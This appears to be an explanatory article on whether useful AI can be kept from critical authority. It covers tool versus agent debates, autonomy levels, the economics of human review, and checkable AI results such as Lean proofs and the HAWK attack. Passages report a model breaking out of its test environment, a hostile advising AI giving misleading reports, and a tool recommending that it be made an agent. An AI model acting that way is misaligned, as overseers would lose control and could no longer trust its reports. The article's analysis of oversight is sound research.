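# Can economically valuable AI be kept away from critical authority?

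## What does it mean to keep an AI system away from critical authority?

A company can use an AI system to help pay its suppliers. The system compares each invoice with the purchase order and delivery note, then recommends, for example, that the company pay a supplier £18,400 on Friday. An employee reads the recommendation and sends the money. The company can also connect the system to its bank, so that the system sends the £18,400 itself and the employee learns of the payment from the bank statement. The same software assesses the invoice in the same way in both arrangements, but only in the first can an employee catch a mistaken recommendation or a forged invoice before the money leaves the account.

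Some people who worry about advanced AI hope to base a safety strategy on that difference. They would let AI systems advise on almost anything but keep people in control of money, software, business operations and machines wherever an error could do great damage. Part of the appeal is that the strategy doesn't require first working out how to give an AI system the right goals. Whether it could last depends on how much of AI's usefulness comes from acting rather than advising, and on what happens to careful users when their competitors are less careful.

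### Authority and agency

Authority here means a system's standing ability to change something outside itself without a person deciding on that change. The system with the bank connection has authority over the company's account, unlike the system that only recommends.

Keeping an AI system away from critical authority means limiting what it can do, whatever its instructions say. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a system's technical access may exceed its authorisation. If a company instructs a system to "recommend only" but leaves the bank password where the system can use it, the company has given it authority despite withholding permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts the control at the point of action for this reason. In its example, a research agent may be able to prepare a valid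 order for a stockbroker, but the surrounding controls forbid it to place the order, so the restriction does not depend on the agent keeping to its role.

Critical authority is authority whose misuse or failure could do harm too large or too fast to correct afterwards. Two properties of a task help identify it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on handing work to AI systems, calls them criticality, which is how severe the consequences of failure are, and reversibility, which is how far someone can undo the effects. Its examples of irreversible tasks include executing a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an email to an outsider, whereas drafting the email is reversible.

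Irreversibility alone does not make authority critical. Nobody can unsend an email to the wrong customer, but the harm is usually small. A company can survive one payment of £18,400 to the wrong account. The ability to change suppliers' bank details and release a whole month's payments at once is more serious, because the money may be gone before anyone checks. Volume also matters, because a permission that is trivial when a system uses it once may be critical at ten thousand uses an hour.

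In an advisory deployment, the system only produces information, and a person decides and acts. Delegation gives the system both a task and the authority to carry it out. Moving from advice to delegation usually removes review, which is a person's check of an output or a proposed action before it takes effect. Sienicki and Sienicki add that permission to act directly can also change how fast the consequences arrive and how far they spread.

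An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages. Agency, the ability to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, is separate from authority, so an agent can still be only an adviser. Suppose an engineer puts an agent on a computer with no network connection and asks for a faster version of a program. The agent writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and rewrites the code, repeating this for thousands of steps without help. Nothing outside the machine changes until the engineer decides to use the result. A system can also have authority with almost no agency, such as a bank's rule that freezes a card after three wrong PINs.

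*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a similar case, in which an agent whose only tool is a calculator runs all day in the background without supervision. The paper also says that developers might justify a fully autonomous agent if it works in a closed environment that prevents it from affecting the outside world. So a policy can withhold critical authority without forbidding agents, but it has to control what their actions can affect.

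### Tools, oracles, genies and sovereigns

The best-known version of the idea comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In May 2011 he spoke by telephone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, about the Singularity Institute, a small group that wanted to work out how to build a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals would be safe for humanity. According to their record of the call and the emails after it (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate how the world would respond to different actions couldn't be designed to report the results instead of acting on them. A few days later he compared such a system to Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the user, who can ask for another one. Google Maps "doesn't drive your car" unless somebody connects the car to it, which Karnofsky thought was neither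 easy nor tempting.

A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, turned this into a general contrast between a "tool" and an "agent". The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument. Both kinds of system first calculate which action A would score highest on some measure P, given a fixed body of data D, but they differ in what they do next.

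- A tool displays A, along with its likely consequences and other actions that also score well.
- An agent executes A.

Karnofsky's argument depends on being able to separate calculation from execution. He held that in nearly all existing software, programmers could isolate the calculation and display its result rather than execute it. IBM's Watson, which answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead have listed its top candidate answers with a score for each. One objection is that a powerful system would have to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its existing data as given and can recommend that its users collect more. He was willing to let a system skip particular human checks once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

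Tallinn's doubts began with the same separation between calculation and execution, since anyone who has the calculation can add the execution back. He described a "master" program that would repeatedly query the predictor and carry out its answers, and asked whether it wouldn't be rather trivial to write. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." This is a real but limited weakness in the proposal. It shows that turning a tool into an agent takes little programming, but not whether people will want to do it or whether anything will stop them.

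Karnofsky's "tool" also combines two ideas. It has no execution step, and it has no aims of its own, so it would have no reason to mislead the people reading its output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, had already argued against the idea of a question-answerer without goals. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes his argument that a system needs goals even to decide how to think about a question. Limits on authority do not settle that dispute, because they apply to the execution step, however the system calculates its output. A system with troublesome aims could still be used only to give advice.

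The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided advanced AI systems into three types by how they act. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives, which may be long-term. In an accounts department, an oracle would tell an employee whether an invoice was genuine, a genie would pay it when told to, and a sovereign would run the company's payments from year to year.

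Bostrom thought these types differed little in ultimate capability, since each could more or less emulate the others. An oracle can produce a plan for people to follow, and a genie's owner can restrict it to answering questions. The distinction matters because the types are different approaches to control. Bostrom also observed that anyone who plans to confine a genie very strictly might do better to ask it for blueprints instead of having it act.

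### Degrees of authority

Many arrangements lie between the system that recommends a payment and the system that runs all the payments. Feng and colleagues divide them into five levels according to the role left to the user. For each level, they describe the same agent, with the same model and tools, answering a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The right-hand column of the table applies their levels to supplier payments.

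| Level | User's role | The agent researching the economy | The same level in an accounts department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans and does the work | An employee works through the invoices and asks the system to check one |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan that the user edits; the two share out the tasks, and the user can take over at any time | The employee and the system divide the pile, and the employee can take back any invoice |
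| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking for preferences and feedback along the way | The system schedules and makes payments, asking which suppliers the company wants to pay early |
| 4 | Approver | Comes to the user only for a password, a blockage or a consequential step | The system pays, and stops for a signature above a set sum |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone; the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch | The system pays everything, and the employee can read the log or switch it off |

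Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has a low level of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, explains that other scales grade autonomy by how well the agent performs. Such a scale makes more autonomy look like the natural result of more capability. Any plan to restrict capable AI requires that systems can become more capable without also becoming more independent, as Feng and colleagues' view implies.

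The five levels record how much a user takes part, but authority also depends on what the system's permissions cover. A level 5 agent on a sealed computer has no outside authority, while a level 4 agent that needs a signature only for transactions above £50,000 has a good deal. A company can therefore reduce a system's authority by bringing a person back in, or by narrowing what the system can reach while still letting it work alone. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents with this narrower kind of permission, which have authority to execute transactions "within predefined limits".

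Commercial products already occupy most of this range. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents on the market at the end of 2025. Chat assistants that take turns with the user were at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents were at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, people worked at level 1 or 2 while setting up an agent, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change with nobody present.

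The level can also vary within a single product. ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to level 4 and asked for approval at sensitive points such as a checkout. The boundary of authority therefore often falls between individual actions, so classifying a whole product as a tool or an agent gives little information about where that boundary is.

### The value claim and the stability claim

Withholding critical authority from AI works as a safety strategy only if two claims are true. The value claim is that AI restricted in this way still provides enough of the benefit. The stability claim is that those who maintain the limits can continue to do so.

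To define "enough" more exactly, let U be the value of an AI system that has authority, before counting any harm, R its value under restriction, and H the expected harm that restriction prevents. The value claim is then that R > U − H, meaning that people lose less by withholding authority than they would from the accidents and misuse it brings. A single company counts only h, the part of the harm that falls on the company itself, so it gains by keeping the restriction only if R > U − h. Since much of the damage from a serious AI failure would fall on other people, h may be far smaller than H.

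Suppose, for illustration, that U is 100, R is 90, H is 30 and h is 5. Society does better with restriction, by 90 to 70, but the company does better without it, by 95 to 90. The value claim is true in this example, yet every company has a reason to drop the limit. Keeping a limit on AI authority is restraint, and dropping it while others keep it is defection. If defectors can use their advantage to undercut restrained firms, those firms must follow them or lose their customers. The systems in use then end up holding the authority that the strategy was meant to withhold. Restraint would only have delayed this outcome, though the delay may be worth having.

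The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose a government enforced a rule that no AI system may apply the brakes on a train, and suppose such systems would have prevented many more crashes than they caused. The limit would hold at first, but passengers would be less safe. Passengers and railways would both have good reason to ask for exceptions, so the limit probably wouldn't last. A large enough failure of the value claim therefore also weakens stability.

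Karnofsky and Tallinn touched on both claims in their first month of emails. Tallinn predicted that groups with competing systems would be under enormous strategic pressure to cut the time each system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but thought the pressure mattered little, because the first reckless owner of such a system would probably win anyway. In the 2012 essay he added that conventional wisdom already considered it extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before people were very sure of it. He argued that anyone who did so in a race for power would be ignoring that wisdom, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Critics answered that the pressure would be general, and the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* called reliance on tools a highly unstable equilibrium.

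Habit has done less than Karnofsky expected to keep developers building tools instead of agents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a shift within a couple of years from question-and-answer chatbots to products that run code and manage files, and acknowledges that the autonomy that makes agents useful also brings new risks. Limits on critical authority may still work, because a firm can let an agent edit files without giving it the bank password. The strategy also assumes that a system cannot take authority nobody gave it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes this by citing an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

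## Why would an AI that acts be worth more than one that advises?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, gives the best-known answer, in two arguments against Karnofsky's proposal. The first is economic. Having a person approve and carry out each step slows down everything else. The second is that systems that choose actions also learn and reason better, so a tool's advice would be worse than an agent's. If Gwern is right, a restricted system is slower and less capable, so its value, R, is well below U, the value of a system with authority.

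### The person as the slowest step

Gwern argues that an AI that acts is worth more because customers want results. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving there. Even excellent advice is of little use to a trader when a price lasts only a few microseconds, because a person can't act that fast.

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967, shows how much a slow step can cost. Suppose a job takes one hour, of which a machine does a share f and a person does the rest, 1 − f. If the machine becomes s times faster and the person does not, the job takes (1 − f) + f/s hours. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

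speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). In Gwern's example, a person overseeing a high-frequency trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision. The limit is then 1/0.5, or 2, so better software can at most double the program's speed.

Gwern adds that the gain from removing the person increases as the machine improves. The table shows this for a job that initially takes an hour of machine work and an hour of human work.

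| Machine's speed | Time with the person | Time without the person | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 66 minutes | 6 minutes | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 60.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 101 times |

A firm might therefore accept that the person takes an hour today, but find the same hour intolerable in two years. Gwern thinks the gain could justify replacing the person even with an AI that is worse in most respects, as long as it is faster or cheaper.

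Amdahl's law sets an upper limit on speedup, and actual gains are often lower. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of them. Teams gained most on tasks that divided cleanly into independent parts and almost nothing on tasks where each step depended on the one before. Even the best cases stayed below Amdahl's limit.

The simple formula also assumes that every step waits for the previous one. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, points out that how long a project takes depends on its longest chain of dependent steps and on when people are available. If a design will be reviewed on Monday, finishing it on Thursday instead of Friday saves no time. By the same reasoning, a review done while other work continues may add no delay.

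Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted work, with human thought about unfamiliar problems as the slow step. It also notes the computer scientist John Gustafson's counterpoint that people can use extra capacity to do more work in the same time. An accounts department that pays its suppliers on Fridays loses nothing if an invoice waits three hours for a signature, and if the number of invoices doubles, it can hire a second approver. A second approver would not help the trading firm, because neither person could decide any faster. Gwern's economic argument is therefore strong where delay itself costs money, but much weaker where the only problem is volume, because a firm can pay for more staff. How long agents wait for people varies with the work.

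In one economic model, restricting AI to advice lowers output even if it causes no delay. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) describes an economy of people with limited time and different amounts of knowledge. A worker who meets a problem in her work produces something only if she can solve it or finds somebody who can. Autonomous AI can take on work itself as well as help others, whereas non-autonomous AI can only help a human worker who is stuck. Output is strictly higher with autonomous AI because, under the restriction, too few people ask for help to keep all the computers busy.

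The least knowledgeable workers earn more when AI can only advise, because it helps them without competing for their jobs, while the most knowledgeable earn more when AI is autonomous. The least knowledgeable would therefore have a reason to support restricting AI to advice, even though this makes the economy as a whole less productive.

In this model a failed attempt produces nothing but does no damage. The result that U exceeds R therefore leaves open whether R exceeds U − H, where H is the harm that restriction prevents. The restriction is also tighter than withholding critical authority, since it would forbid an AI system to draft a contract unaided even if a lawyer read the draft before anybody signed it. If AI could complete such work and submit it for approval, some of the idle computers would be used.

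### Better answers through action

Gwern's argument about intelligence starts with the choices a system makes while answering a question or learning to answer it, such as which part of an image to examine, how long to keep computing, or which example to study next. Better choices give better answers for the same effort.

Suppose a system must find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". It needs roughly 100 randomly chosen examples to locate the point to within 0.01. If it can choose its own examples, which researchers call active learning, it needs only seven, because it can ask about the middle of the remaining range each time. More generally, for a permitted error of ε, active learning reduces the number of examples from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

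AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, gained even more from acting. It reached professional standard by learning to predict the moves in records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Self-play exposed it to positions that the records did not contain. Gwern notes that programs trained only on such records can respond badly to strategies so poor that no human in the records tried them.

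He claims that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards for its actions, becomes worthwhile once problems are hard enough. He does not think it should replace every other kind of training. He calls it "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and accepts that it can need far more computation.

AlphaGo needed no outside authority, because all its actions were moves on a simulated board. The same is true of a system that chooses where to look in an image. These examples support giving an AI agency, which a developer can do inside a sealed environment.

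*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. In its experiment, seven language models did tasks in six areas, including mathematics, chemistry and following instructions, both with and without an isolated virtual computer on which they could run code and manage files. With the computer, GPT-5's score in mathematics rose from 87.8% to 97.9%, and the largest gain for any model was 15.5 points. In one task, a model had to write three sentences of exactly equal length with no words in common, so it wrote a program to search for them.

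Scores rose in 34 of the 42 comparisons and fell in the other eight. Four of those eight involved the smallest model, which tended to use the computer aimlessly. Cheng and colleagues then trained this model by reinforcement learning inside the virtual computer. The training raised its mathematics score there from 32.5% to 53.3%, and also raised its score when it answered without a computer, from 46.0% to 51.0%.

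The virtual computers had internet access, and one model used it to download chemistry software. But the six larger models fetched something from outside in only about 6% of their steps, while they handled files in 21%. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the computer itself, although a few downloads may have mattered a lot.

Some information is available only outside the sealed environment. Gwern gives the example of YouTube, whose recommendation system used to predict the next video a user would watch. Its replacement learned from the later effects of its own recommendations, and the lead developer called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. A system can't learn how viewers respond without showing them something, so here the argument supports giving an AI some outside authority, though recommending videos requires far less of it than moving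 money or controlling machinery.

### Can an agent always imitate a tool?

Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always just give its answer, so it matches the tool when action is useless and does better when action helps. The logic is that adding options cannot make the best available option worse.

That is true of the best option, but an agent's value depends on the option it actually takes. Gwern addresses part of this difficulty by adding the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. Its goals must also match its owner's, and its mistakes while learning must be tolerable. The proof leaves out the harm from wrong actions, which is the reason for restricting authority. In his own trading example, Gwern mentions the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital and says that in such a fast business it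 can be hard for people to find a fault and intervene before the losses mount.

In *Friend or Foe* (2025), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang show how an extra option can make things worse. They imagine a risky treatment that works for 40% of patients. Each correct treatment scores 1, each mistaken one scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. A doctor who knows only the 40% figure should treat nobody, for an average score of 0.

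Suppose an AI system now reports how success relates to a further attribute, which divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who would benefit, the AI reports this truthfully, and the average score is 0.4. In the worst case, the AI has hostile aims and reports that the treatment works for two-thirds of the larger group, when it works for none of them. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with everything the doctor knows. She treats everyone in the larger group, and the average score is −0.6.

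The AI in this model only advises, but the doctor always follows its report, so its advice has the same effect as acting. Fudenberg and Liang find that the doctor can control the AI by limiting how many patients it can affect. If a quarter of patients need treatment, and the AI can use only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1%. Letting the AI affect more patients improves the best case and worsens the worst case, so whether an owner gains by giving a system more scope depends on how much the owner trusts it.

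### A planner that recommends itself

In the LessWrong post *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which is intelligent and perhaps very powerful. Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan, since it could be a side effect of something complicated.

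The argument that an AI tool would recommend turning itself into an agent assumes that the tool includes itself among the available resources and can assess what it could do as an agent. It also assumes that the tool ranks plans by how well they achieve the stated goal, without counting people's loss of control against them. Someone would still have to carry out the plan. A navigation program that scores only routes cannot recommend that it be made an agent, but a general adviser on running a company might.

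One commenter suggested telling the tool to do a limited task and stop. The reply was that the tool could suggest a plan and stop as instructed, but the plan could still be to turn the tool into an agent. Restricted authority deals with this problem when the recommendation is explicit, because the owner can read it and refuse. It offers less protection if the owner cannot tell what the plan would do.

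Even a perfectly honest adviser would often recommend delegation, for the reasons Gwern gives. If a company asks how to make more money, and connecting the adviser to its bank would make it more money, then the correct answer is to recommend doing so.

### When review pays

Whether a company keeps a person between the AI and the bank depends on what the person's checks cost and what they prevent. Let c be the cost of one review, including the cost of the delay. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, q the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action, and L the loss if nobody catches it. Without review, the expected loss per action is pL. With review, the company pays c and still loses p(1 − q)L on average, because some errors get past the reviewer. Review is therefore worthwhile when

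p × q × L > c

Suppose 1% of actions are wrong, a reviewer catches half of them, each uncaught error costs $1,000, and each review costs $2. A review then prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $5, which is more than it costs. If a better model reduces the error rate to 0.1%, the same review prevents an average loss of 50 cents, which is less than it costs. Review breaks even at an error rate of 0.4%.

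Manufacturers have used a version of this rule for decades. The quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming held that, under certain conditions, a factory should inspect either every incoming part or none, depending on how the defect rate compares with the ratio of inspection cost to repair cost. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats his example of a television maker that spent 30 cents testing each circuit. A defective circuit cost $30 to repair later, but only 15 in 100,000 were defective, so the tests wasted almost $18 on every 60-circuit television. Deming still advised inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's process was stable. But in several of the factories that Papadakis examined in 1985, the process did not improve enough, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

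*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads financial documents. It implies that a company should vary its confidence threshold by field, since a misread total may cost far more than a misread reference number. The paper adds that reviewers can introduce errors. If a model errs once in a thousand actions, and its reviewer catches half of those errors but spoils one in every thousand correct actions, review does more harm than good even when it is free. Gwern describes something similar in "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs. As the programs improved, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided the games.

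Better models therefore weaken the private case for review by reducing p. Faster models can weaken it further by raising c, because more work waits on each decision. But the case can grow stronger if companies trust a better model with larger sums, which raises L, or if AI tools make the reviewer's job cheaper.

The catch rate q is also uncertain, and companies may overestimate it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what might have gone wrong. At a catch rate of 10%, the review in the first example would prevent only $1 of loss, so it would not pay for itself even with the weaker model.

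The case for review can disappear even when rare losses remain enormous. An action with a one-in-ten-million chance of losing $10 million gives the same 50 cents as the improved model above. A company that takes 10,000 such actions a day should expect the loss about once every 1,000 days. If the company could not survive losing $10 million, the average is a poor guide. The calculation also omits any harm to outsiders.

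The company would also struggle to know whether review was worth its cost. Suppose it has completed a million of these actions without a failure. That record is compatible with a risk of one in ten million, at which review does not pay, but also with one in a million, at which each review is worth $5. A clean record makes it easy to argue for removing the reviewer, although it provides little evidence about the kind of loss that makes authority critical.

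The condition so far treats each action separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models errors that spread from one unchecked action to the next. Full autonomy can then be a mistake even where a single review costs more than the harm it prevents, because each additional unchecked action adds more expected harm than the last. In the paper's example, when an agent's expected harm per action is a third of the review cost, about a fifth of its actions should be reviewed.

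### Delegating some problems or all of them

Besides deciding whether to check an AI's actions, an owner must decide which kinds of problem to hand over to it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice for a principal, who decides whether to delegate to an agent that may have different beliefs and values. The analysis also covers the agent's reach, which is the set of actions available to it.

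The argument begins with a theorem that Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 for a principal and agent who share values. The principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision if and only if she totally trusts the agent's beliefs. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she expects it to be at least t as well.

Herrmann and colleagues then allow values to differ. The principal will be willing to delegate everything only if the agent shares every strict preference between two actions that she would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. If they would disagree about a pair of actions, one can construct a decision in which those are the only two options and the choice matters only in the circumstances where they disagree. The agent picks the one she likes less, so delegating that decision makes her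 worse off. The theorem assumes that the set of possible actions is rich enough for such decisions to exist. Under that assumption, delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment.

Delegating one kind of problem is much less demanding, because the principal only needs a better average result across the problems she expects. In one example, Alice can open any of three boxes, each with a known set of possible payoffs. Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can also open two other boxes, which never lose money. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice wins an average of about 0.67 per decision and Bob wins 1.90. Alice should delegate to Bob even if he charges her a fee of 1, which makes their interests differ.

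The example works because Bob's additional boxes are good. Herrmann and colleagues note that greater reach makes delegation worse if it exposes the principal to worse options, as access to a company's bank account may do. Their theorems also assume that both parties are ideally rational and have consistent beliefs and values, which they say real AI systems often lack. They regard near-perfect alignment as a minimum for universal delegation and expect opaque systems to make the problem harder. Within those limits, their results support letting an imperfectly aligned system match a company's invoices, but not decide everything else.

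## Which valuable uses of AI need no outside authority?

If a company doesn't let an AI system pay invoices, it loses some of the system's value, because somebody else has to make the payments. But an owner can withhold outside authority and still get nearly the full value from work where the answer is most of what the customer wants and is much easier to check than to find.

To find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633, someone could divide by each prime in turn and reach the answer on the twenty-fourth try, at 89. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows as the numbers get larger, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that online encryption depends on it. The person checking doesn't need to trust whoever supplied the factors, so it makes no difference whether an AI system that found them had good aims.

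NP is the set of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the subset it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists think that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers will always be hard to find even though they are easy to check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow has long predicted that AI would nonetheless deliver most of the practical benefits of P = NP. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, he writes that he is running out of real-world problems, other than code-breaking, that would still need P = NP.

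### Proofs that a computer can check

In November 2026 an internal research version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since 1979. The theorem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the rows of a two-by-two table are a, b and c, d, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For large tables, both are sums of an enormous number of products. A shortcut lets a computer find the determinant of an n-by-n table in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n.

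Claude proved that no such shortcut exists for computing the permanent with addition and multiplication. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some positive constant c. No fixed power n^k is enough, because n^k equals 2^(k log n), with logarithms to base 2, and c(log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k log n.

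Claude also wrote a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). Such work needs only a computer on which to write and test the proof. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation, and the company published the result before any mathematician had gone through the argument by hand.

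It could do so because Lean checks every step of a proof. A Lean proof is code in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, down to the foundations of mathematics. The part of Lean called the kernel rejects the proof if any step fails. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that this certifies the result well beyond what a journal would normally require.

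Until recently, such a check took more work than most people could give it. The mathematician Thomas Hales led a project that took about 20 years of human work to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres. He reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) that Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. So AI is finding more answers and also making more answers checkable.

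Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intended. The Xena project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem with a small mistake. The correct theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The faulty version covers all of Lean's "natural numbers", which include 0. It is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement.

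Nobody could then prove that false statement in Lean, so the mistake would be noticed. A statement that is true but weaker than the paper's is easier to overlook. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. For one paper on an algebra conjecture open since 1960, the Lean code proved only a corollary. The gap can also be small. Fortnow mentions in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's formal refutation of a well-known conjecture about logic problems has a slightly weaker bound than the accompanying paper.

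How much people must read depends on the statement and hardly at all on the length of the proof. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry, rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, required much less reading because experts had already vetted its statement in Lean's public library. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof in November 2026, volunteers confirmed it within about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how they used two independent tools to confirm that the code proved the library's statement, then ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages.

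Careless checking can give an AI system some authority, because Lean code is a program and compiling it runs it. The Xena project's author put the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because code from an AI could in theory delete his files. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof worked on an inert export, which malicious code in the original could not affect.

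A verified proof may still not give mathematicians everything they want from it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version of the proof would run to 60,000 pages. Mathematicians know from it that the hypothesis is true, but they also read proofs for ideas they can use elsewhere. According to Quanta Magazine, VP ≠ VNP matters mostly to complexity theorists for now.

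The method has more obvious commercial value in software. A team at Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic, 2026). Someone who wants safer software can use such a proof without giving Claude access to the machines that run the software. The proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down, so choosing the right properties is like stating the theorem correctly.

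### An attack that anyone can test

Some AI results can be checked easily without Lean. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

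Several copies of the model worked together in a sandbox with mathematical software and published research. One copy found a way to make the central idea work after another had dismissed it as infeasible. A researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography gave occasional advice, mostly about keeping track of ideas and choosing software. The model had a great deal of agency, but the job didn't require access to a bank, a network or anyone's real messages.

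The attack uses a previously unexploited symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but their keys would have to double in size to provide the intended security.

Someone can test such an attack by creating a key, running the program without showing it the key, and checking whether it finds the right one. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. Renting such a server for that long costs perhaps tens of dollars, compared with the $100,000 spent on discovery. A successful run leaves little doubt that the weakness is real, though it does not confirm every estimate for the larger versions.

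People then decided how to respond. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and notified the US standards agency's public mailing list when it published the attack. According to a September 2026 article on PostQuantum.com, the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. The discovery was valuable because it spared people from adopting a weak standard, and the model needed no authority for that.

If companies had already been using HAWK, the same output could have let a criminal forge signatures, however tightly Anthropic had confined the model. Withholding authority from an AI system does not limit what people do with its answers. Anthropic itself asks how researchers should respond if a model breaks a system that people rely on.

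### A drug that needs trials anyway

Drug discovery shows that restricting an AI's authority can sacrifice little of its value, even when its work is slow and expensive to check. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target and design a molecule that blocks it. That molecule, rentosertib, is an experimental treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The software worked with biological data and chemical models. Chemists made the candidate molecules, and the company tested them in the laboratory and in animals before any patient took one.

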